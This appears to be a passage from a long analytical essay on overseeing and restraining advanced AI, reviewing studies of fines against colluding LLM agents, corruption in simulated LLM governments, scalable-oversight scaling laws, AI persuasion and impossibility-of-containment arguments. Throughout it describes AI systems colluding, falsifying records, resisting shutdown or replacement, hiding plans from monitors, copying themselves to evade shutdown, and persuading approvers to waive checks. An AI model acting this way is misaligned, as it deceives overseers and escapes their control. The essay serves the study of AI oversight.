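In the model, the ruler does best by hiring the most competent general available and limiting his resources, because a poor general wastes whatever he receives. For AI, this suggests using a capable enforcer with narrow permissions rather than a weak one with wide permissions. But the ruler fully controls the army's resources, whereas a superintelligent system might acquire money or computing power for itself.

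The reassuring result also depends on *c*, the cost of a coup. If *c* were zero, a stronger enemy would reduce the value of loyalty and the value of a coup in the same proportion, and so would not affect the general's choice. An AI system that could attempt a coup with an expendable copy might be close to that case.

A guardian can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army may decline to put down an uprising, and that competent armies have less reason to save the ruler because they often survive a change of regime. An AI enforcer could similarly ignore violations. Humans might find this much harder to recognise than open rebellion, because an enforcer would also report no violations if the systems it supervised were behaving well.

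### Fines in a simulated market

Penalties can work well on AI agents that have no way to attack the enforcer. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which companies decide how much to produce and total output sets the price. Two language models ran rival companies that could each make the same two products. In earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues, models in this position divided the market without exchanging messages, so that each company made mostly one product and faced little competition in it.

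Some specialisation is normal, because each company may be able to make one product more cheaply. The researchers therefore calculated the outcome expected under ordinary competition and graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far each run departed from it. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the others, and ran each of three conditions 90 times.

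In the first condition, the models had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written prohibition. In the third, an ordinary program monitored output and market shares, and another part of the system imposed penalties. A company that seemed to be colluding first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the system could suspend the company from the market for a few rounds. A company could regain good standing if the market became more competitive, which gave it a reason to stop colluding after being caught.

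| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The prohibition alone did not reliably improve results. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both companies used Grok 4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Monitoring and penalties lowered the grade in all six pairings.

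Reading the rules was not enough to make the models comply, however. The system imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it warned or punished at least one company in 81 of the 90 runs. This is acceptable in a market, where a few rounds of high prices do limited harm, but it would be much less acceptable for an offence that needed to succeed only once.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalties. In every round, companies in the third condition learned what the system was monitoring, whether they were in trouble and how to recover, while those in the second received only a fixed text. Regular feedback without fines might have produced part of the improvement. The monitoring program and the final grades also relied on similar measures of specialisation and market share, so the grading might have missed the same forms of collusion as the program. Bracale Syrnikov and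 colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game the fixed thresholds.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach more generally in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour once agents pursue their own goals and can deceive people, so they would use monitoring, rewards and sanctions to make compliance the agents' best option. The market experiment supports this for agents that cannot alter the monitoring program or escape a fine. But an agent with its own goals and the ability to deceive people would also have a reason to attack the enforcer, and the models in the experiment had no opportunity to do that.

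### Corruption in simulated governments

Real governments give some of their members the job of punishing others. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank. They compared three simplified templates of government, which they do not claim describe real countries. The "communist" template concentrated authority in a small executive. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for labour organisations. The "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts, and added an audit office and independent regulators.

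Another language model checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and obstruction of audits. A run counted as a failure if even one segment was serious enough. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of runs with any such failure, and the second is the share with severe, direct corruption, such as bribery or theft. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

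| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 75% / 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% / 10% | 10% / 0% | 80% / 40% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% / 60% | 70% / 30% | 90% / 50% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% / 70% | 100% / 80% | 90% / 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% / 80% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except that "sufficiently capable models under weak constraints" can overwhelm it. Their evidence for the exception is a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which failed on every measure in every run. The larger Qwen model had less severe corruption in two of the three templates, and the much more capable GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed less often in all three. Severe corruption did rise with size among the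 three smallest Qwen models, but the results as a whole do not show that capability overwhelms structure. Something particular to the 4B model seems a more likely explanation for its failures.

The evidence that structure matters is better but still thin, because each cell in the table represents only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's failure rate was 10% in the socialist template (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 44.5%) and 80% in the federal one (44.4% to 97.5%). GPT-5 mini's intervals for the same two templates overlap widely.

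The federal template's results are the hardest to reconcile with the hope that a separation of powers can restrain AI agents. Claude failed twice as often under the federal template as under the centralised communist one, and GPT-5 mini did only slightly better under the federal template. One possible reason is that the federal template had 28 agents while the others had 21 and 23, so it had more chances to produce the single bad segment that counted as a failure. In a sample of 200 segments, a majority of human annotators also disagreed with 18% of the judging model's accusations, and a few false alarms could make a clean run look corrupt.

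Weak enforcement may have contributed too. The simulation did not let one agent force another to act. A court could presumably condemn an official but might not have been able to remove one, and this would matter most in a system that relies on courts and auditors. Vedanta and Kumaraguru did not test that explanation. The experiment is worth repeating with courts whose rulings automatically freeze an official's budget or powers.

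### Punishing a system that can be copied

The researchers knew that a fine would count as a loss for the models in the simulated market, because they had told the models to maximise profit. No one can know what would punish an AI system whose goals are unknown.

The size of a penalty is the difference between what happens to an agent that gets caught and what happens to one that behaves. If a developer replaces every model after six months anyway, replacing one for misconduct shortens its use by at most six months. A developer that wants to deter misconduct may therefore have to offer well-behaved systems a benefit they would lose if caught misbehaving, such as a longer period of use.

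Penalties are weaker against an AI model that runs as many copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies that share an aim, and it shuts down one that it catches falsifying a report. The remaining copies still have 99.9% of the original capacity to pursue the aim. The company could threaten to shut down all 1,000, but doing so would halt its own business, so the threat might not be credible as a response to one false report.

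Retraining changes a system's goals, so a system that tries to preserve its goals might try harder to avoid retraining than to avoid any fine. The threat of retraining could therefore be a powerful deterrent, but it could also give the system a strong reason to hide its goals from the developer. A threat can also provoke the conduct it is meant to prevent, as happened in simulated tests where models misbehaved because they faced replacement.

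Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the record of warnings and fines to train models. Training would change a model's behaviour directly, so the model would not need to foresee a penalty or care about it. But the model might only learn to avoid the monitors, like the OpenAI agent that stopped revealing its plans to cheat.

Another option is to punish the owner. A court cannot imprison a program, but it can fine the person or company that runs it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes applying this principle in a marketplace where agents with different owners work together. Every agent would be traceable to a human owner, who would put up collateral and bear the cost of the agent's misconduct. This would give owners a reason to choose their agents carefully and supervise them. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner willing to lose the money could keep a malicious agent running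 until somebody detected it.

Fining owners deters only misconduct that owners can foresee and prevent. A hospital can reasonably be fined for giving an AI system access to the wrong records, but it may be unable to discover that the system has a hidden aim. The fine would still encourage hospitals to avoid systems they could not supervise, which might be its main benefit. Fines also deter less when the possible damage exceeds what the owner can pay. An owner with £1 million whose agent could cause £1 billion of damage has little financial reason to care about the other £999 million.

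### Shutdown and acceptance of correction

Shutting a system down can stop harm even if the system does not care about being stopped, so overseers do not have to know what it wants. But they must act in time and reach every copy. If an agent can copy itself to an outside computer in one minute and its overseers take ten to notice and respond, they will shut down only the copy they know about.

A system may resist shutdown merely because it has a task to finish. If finishing is worth 10 to it and being shut down is worth 0, it gains by disabling the switch, provided that doing so is easy and safe. The developer could try to make shutdown valuable too, but if shutdown were worth more than 10, the system would have a reason to cause its own shutdown. At exactly 10 the system would be indifferent, but nobody can yet set a trained model's values that precisely.

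Developers can instead try to train a system to accept correction, which is a form of motivation control. Unlike an agent that fears a penalty, one that accepts correction has no reason to hide evidence or weaken its enforcer. Penalties can conflict with this training, because using shutdown as a punishment may teach a system to avoid it. It would probably be better to shut systems down routinely, for maintenance as well as after misconduct, and to respond to minor offences by reducing a system's permissions.

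Microsoft AI is trying to write such acceptance into its models' rules with its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that aims to keep humans in control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The magazine THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

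The written prohibition's failure in the market experiment is only weak evidence against this plan. The researchers put their prohibition in the models' instructions, next to a goal of maximising profit, while Microsoft intends its code to shape how it develops the models. Microsoft published the draft without having used it in training, so nobody yet knows how well its models will follow it. Developers could test a trained model by giving it a chance to disable its off switch, but a model that recognised the test might leave the switch alone for that reason.

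## How oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

An overseer that reliably catches misconduct by a slightly stronger agent may miss it in a much stronger one. How quickly the detection rate falls as the gap grows depends on the task, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this decline.

### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. A player called the Houdini tries to get past the overseer, and a player called the Guard tries to stop it. Both have Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from the difference between two scores. If the Houdini's rating is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, then

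Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues expect skill to stay flat until a player is able enough to understand the game, then rise in proportion to general ability, and level off once the player has nothing left to learn. They tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the results roughly followed the expected curve. The best programs had found the winning strategy, which is to leave the opponent with a multiple of five, so a more capable model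 could not improve on them.

The upper plateau helps some overseers. If an overseer never makes a mistake at a task, such as comparing two account numbers, a more capable agent cannot beat it there and would have to find a way around the task.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four more realistic games. In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are the Houdinis. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers talk and vote to identify one secret killer. In the code game, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that the Guard reviews. In the wargame, a third model narrates a story in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. The researchers measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

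| Game | Who gained more from general ability | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Code review | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Guard | 9.4% |

With a gap this wide, the judge in Debate is barely more accurate than random guessing. The judge seems to do much better than the other Guards because picking a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

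The middle column is more encouraging. Stronger judges were right more often, and stronger debaters misled them no more often than weak ones did. Even in the code game, stronger models mainly got better at writing faulty programs that still ran and passed their tests, and the faults in those programs were no harder for the Guard to spot than those of weaker models. Developers could therefore favour kinds of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the agent.

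The percentages deserve little weight. The ratings of the study's models spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue in a straight line. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now very old. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a system pursuing its own aims may act differently. Escaping in a story is much easier than escaping from a real company. The debaters always opposed each other, so the game did not test collusion. No human served as an overseer, and nobody knows how many points ahead of people a superintelligent system would be.

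### A chain of overseers

People could oversee a far stronger system indirectly, by trusting a weak system to check a slightly stronger one, then trusting that system to check the next, and so on. Carlsmith's hope of building up help from weaker AI systems depends on something like this. Engels and colleagues work out when such a chain is worth having.

Suppose that overseers and agents gain skill at the same rate as their general ability grows. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and *n* the number of equal steps. Let *A* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which it would lead an agent of equal general ability, perhaps because it can read all the agent's records. Every step has to succeed, so

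chance of success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*D* ÷ *n* − *A*) ÷ 400))]^*n*

With a total gap of 800 and a built-in advantage of 400, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Overseer's position | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 300 ahead | 85% | 27% |
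| 16 | 50 | 350 ahead | 88% | 13% |

More steps help at first because each overseer faces a weaker opponent. But even with no capability gap, an overseer with a 400-point advantage would lose one game in eleven. Beyond four steps, the smaller gaps barely improve the odds at each step, and every added step is another chance to fail.

The overseers' built-in advantage matters much more than the number of steps in the chain. Without it, a single step works best, succeeding about 1% of the time. With an advantage of 800 points, a chain of four or five steps succeeds about 88% of the time. A developer would therefore do better to give each overseer more evidence or an easier task than to add another layer of overseers.

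Even an 88% success rate is poor if a single failure is permanent. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States expects nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

The formula also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Shared blind spots, which weaken layered approval through common-cause failure, would help here because every step has to succeed. If the four steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 76% of the time instead of 33%. But the formula does not account for a system that passes its own check with a small flaw that makes it a worse overseer of the next one.

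### Checking and finding

An overseer's advantage is largest when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a university has to fit 300 exams into ten days so that no student has two at once. Finding a timetable may take an enormous search, but a clerk can check one by looking through each student's exams for clashes, no matter how clever the system that wrote it.

A claim that something can't be done is harder to check than a claim that it can. If the system reports that no ten-day timetable exists and asks for twelve days, its overseers may have no quick way to find out whether it is right. A system that wanted more money or computing power could exploit this by claiming that a task was impossible without them.

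Oversight by a weaker party works best on mathematical proofs. In a formal language such as Lean, every line of a proof must follow from earlier lines or accepted axioms by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check that it does. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of this kind for results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The checking programs could not have found any of these proofs. People still have to read the formal statement carefully, because a mistake in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial.

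Overseers can check only parts of a practical plan this way. If an AI system designs a flood barrier, engineers can check that it withstands a stated load and that the budget adds up. They have no similar check for whether their requirements cover everything the city cares about, such as the barrier's effect on a town downstream. A design could meet every listed requirement and still do harm through something nobody thought to include.

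Policies are even harder to evaluate, because their effects appear late and mixed with the effects of other events. A randomised trial can isolate a policy's effects, as Olken's did for audits of village roads, but trials are slow, and they cannot test a policy such as a treaty, which applies to the whole country at once.

An overseer can eventually check forecasts against events. If a system gives each of 1,000 events a 90% chance, about 900 should happen, and the overseer can count them. But chance alone would often move that total by about ten, so the count would not reveal a handful of deliberate lies. Other forecasts can't be tested because people act on them. If a system warns that the electricity grid will fail unless the system stays in charge of it, and the managers believe this and leave it in charge, they will never learn whether the warning was true.

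Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls tasks that are hard to evaluate "fuzzy" and asks whether AI progress on checkable tasks will carry over to them. If it doesn't, the capability gap could be narrower on fuzzy tasks, which would help overseers, because developers struggle to train a skill they cannot grade. But developers may also train systems on ratings from people who cannot check the answers. This rewards answers that seem right to the raters, so a system's answers might become convincing faster than they become correct.

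### Persuasion

An agent could use persuasion to get past any check that depends on a person's consent. It would not have to forge an invoice or break into anything if it could convince a manager to authorise its payment or an engineer to delay shutting it down.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI systems have become, using almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

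The AI systems shifted views by 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters improved slightly, though the gain could be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

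The advantage also held in another experiment involving real money, in which each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. It usually wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

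An organisation could therefore limit how much an agent can write to an approver, and how quickly. These limits are easy to impose and probably worth having, but the agent would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. They could also prevent the agent from fully explaining a complicated proposal.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little protection if the agent needs only one approval, because the manager may release the money within minutes.

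Truth does not reliably protect people from misleading arguments either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and accuracy gave no consistent advantage. Later corrections undid the effect of the misleading arguments, which supports letting a critic reply. Instructing a model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at misleading people, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

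All of these were open arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

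Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point change could easily have been due to chance.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. This lack of opportunity does not fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many of its arguments and were no more persuaded. That may be because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case. Users of the covert chatbot also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using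 it.

The open conversation better shows how an approval process might fail, because an approver has to read the agent's case as part of the job, while a voter can avoid talking about economics. The covert result is more reassuring about an office assistant that tries to change its colleagues' views over several months. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could look for it by comparing answers to the same questions. They also note that their chatbot followed deliberately restrained instructions and might have been more effective if trained to persuade.

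Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having large effects outside research studies. This makes it less likely that current systems can talk anyone into anything, although people might not notice covert persuasion that worked. Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is also far easier than getting a trained missile officer to commit a crime.

A persuasive agent can defeat a check more easily when more people can each waive it alone. Suppose 50 employees can each restore an agent's internet access, and the agent has a 2% chance of persuading any one of them. If their responses are independent and it can approach them all, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If two particular people must both agree, its chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. An organisation could also require both people to wait a day and hear from a critic before deciding, and have its software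 enforce limits that nobody can waive during a conversation.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues make the more sweeping claim that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. They first made the argument in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

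Now suppose that a different checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Take any harmless program *T* and write a new one with two instructions:

1. Run *T* until it stops.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program causes harm only if *T* stops. A harm checker that was always right could therefore be used to determine whether any program *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *T*, so no harm checker can be right about every program.

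Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligent system by assuming that the system could run any program on any input, including a description of the state of the world. They define containment as stopping the system from acting whenever it would cause harm and letting it act otherwise. No procedure can do this without error for every possible program.

The proof is correct, but its implications for real systems are more limited than its conclusion suggests. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a University of Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, explains why. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, the lack of a procedure that works for all programs does not prevent engineers from proving something about one program, especially if they wrote it with that proof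 in mind.

A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 programs with five states had resisted all analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

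An overseer can also avoid the difficulty by accepting some unnecessary rejections. For example, a checker could approve only programs that repeat each instruction a fixed number of times, since these always stop. It would reject many harmless programs but would never approve one that ran forever. Other restraints do not involve prediction. A bank can refuse to release £40,000 without a second credential even if it does not know what the agent's program would have done next.

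Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so limited. CSER replies that even a system better than humans at everything they routinely do would not have to run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, similarly propose building AI systems from parts already proved to be aligned and making sure the systems always stop. Developers do not build today's large neural networks this way, so the proposal shows that the theorem can be avoided but does not provide a usable method.

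Practical limits are a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Any real computer has a finite memory, so in theory someone could check every state it might reach. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Even a perfect method of checking would need a precise definition of harm. Nobody has one, though Alfonseca and colleagues assume one for the sake of argument.

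*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite their own programs. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safe one will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding AI supervisors does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, and so is just as hard to certify. But he accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, although the calculation might be too long to finish. An overseer could therefore demand a new check before each change and refuse any change that nobody could verify. This might greatly slow the system's improvement, and competitors might not wait. The result also concerns guaranteed safety, whereas Engels and colleagues' chain aims only for a good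 chance of success.

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that partial safety does not count as safety if a failure could end humanity. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He also points out that nobody has shown that the problem of control can be solved.

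Even a small risk adds up if people keep taking it. Suppose each new system has a probability *p* of permanently escaping control. If the risks are independent, the chance of still having control after *k* systems is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. It falls below half after 7 systems if *p* is 10%, and after 69 if *p* is 1%. If *p* instead started at 10% and halved with each new system, the chance of never losing control would be about 81%. For *p* to fall like that, oversight would have to improve faster than the systems it oversees.

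## Whether states and corporations are a fair comparison

A citizen who disputes a tax bill or a customer who sues a bank faces an organisation with far more money, expertise and staff, and sometimes wins. Several writers conclude that people already know how to restrain superhuman agents, because they restrain states and corporations.

### The case for the comparison

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, make the most ambitious version of this comparison in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They argue that intelligence has always been social. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. The accounting system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". A modern corporation or state similarly acts in ways that no individual member fully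 controls. They expect advanced AI to grow into a huge society of people and AI agents rather than one giant mind.

In that case, designing institutions for AI agents matters as much as designing the agents. Evans and colleagues compare the usual method of training models on human ratings to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can cope with billions of agents. They instead propose "institutional alignment", in which AI agents could have well-defined roles like those of the judge, attorneys and jury, which make a courtroom work whoever fills them. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might review the executive branch's risk assessments. Without such systems, they warn, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders who collude. They are surely right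 that regulators will need AI if the companies they regulate have it, but they report no tests of such auditors.

*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (*AI & Society*, 2024) argues that superintelligence would have a precedent in states, which already combine many different intelligences to pursue superhuman goals. States also have two problems that worry AI researchers: agents with aims of their own, and the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The article suggests checks and balances as one remedy and legitimacy as another, using the political theorist Hannah Arendt's concept of how the preferences of a state's own people constrain what it does.

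Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* treats civilisation as a whole as the superintelligence. In its account, civilisation serves human interests reasonably well because it increasingly runs on voluntary cooperation, which both sides enter only if they expect to gain. The chapter presents the American founders as facing an alignment problem, because they feared powerful institutions with the wrong aims. They designed their checks more to prevent tyranny than to get the best possible government, and accepted that this would make decisions slower. AI systems could join this arrangement as new players, each too small to overrun the others.

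The comparison draws on centuries of evidence, which no laboratory experiment can offer. Courts also have long experience judging agents whose minds they cannot read. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) points out that the law has often replaced tests of what someone intended with tests of what a reasonable person would have done. A judge can find that a company poisoned a river without working out what the company believed. Hidden aims alone therefore do not put an AI system beyond the reach of law.

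### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic, but for different reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can still keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They also think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

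Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors assess a system before and during its use, and the principle of least privilege limits it to the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when some measurement passes a safe limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action, because that person would start approving actions without properly checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole plant.

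Later in 2025 they restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, writing that controlling AI without first giving it good aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many limits on a system's power, such as a bank's requirement for a second credential, are outside the system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems have since beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that small charitable donations are a poor test, because people often give willingly, so these results don't refute the prediction as worded. But their reasoning looks weaker, because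 they think speed gives AI a decisive advantage in only a few tasks, and much of the AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments came from writing a great deal very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favour control, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. This is convincing for a system whose errors are visible. But a system that did excellent work while hiding a bad aim would be profitable, and its owner would have a strong commercial reason to give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish. Their distinction between capability and power is sound, but it protects people only if companies keep refusing to give capable systems power.

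### A central bank and a Roman dictator

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) describes two principal-agent problems that Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. The first is between the people who commission an AI system and the people who build it, and standard management techniques can handle it. The second is between people and the finished system, and he thought restraining a superintelligent system would need new techniques.

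In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) suggests that the old techniques might fail because theories of government assume that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. Nobody has had to defend this assumption because it has always been true. Rost first examines existing institutions, then a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty.

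Central banks are his example of an expertise gap that institutions can manage. Most legislators know much less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can still hold the bank to account. The bank has to be transparent, so it publishes minutes and holds press conferences. Its leaders have to answer for its decisions by testifying before the legislature, and politicians can sanction those leaders by replacing them. If the minutes are vague, a committee can question the governor. If the governor's answers are unhelpful, politicians can still see that prices have risen too fast and appoint someone else. Staff economists help them tell a good explanation from a bad one.

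Now suppose a superintelligent system sets interest rates. It publishes its full reasoning, but no economist can follow it. It answers the committee's questions, but the members cannot tell whether the answers are honest. They have the legal power to replace it but do not know whether they should, since inflation might have been worse under anyone else. Transparency, answerability and sanction all fail because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. This is a common-cause failure among checks that looked independent when the agent was human. Rost adds that the system might be able to evade a sanction even if the committee were right to impose it.

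Rost distinguishes two reasons why the economists cannot follow the reasoning. Reasoning is opaque if people merely lack access or tools, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with complete access. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its reasoning was opaque because its developer kept the workings secret, and disclosure would solve that problem. Rost expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be incomprehensible but accepts that his conclusions would change substantially if it were merely opaque.

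Overseers don't always need to follow a system's reasoning. A law could suspend the rate-setting system automatically if inflation stayed above 5% for a year, and applying it would require only a published price index. Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess results. But targets can leave things out, as the flood barrier's requirements could, and the system might understand what was missing better than the legislators did.

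Rost's other main case is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Senate could have someone appointed with full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, a community that expected him to step down, and real consequences if he refused. But it was fragile. Julius Caesar, who had an army loyal to him personally, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

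A superintelligent system would have a much larger advantage than Cincinnatus had, and it might not care about its reputation. Rost considers whether it might still accept correction because it had good aims, could not break through the barriers around it, or decided for itself that human trust was worth keeping. All of these are possible, but only the barriers would be an external check, and nobody has demonstrated any that would hold such a capable system.

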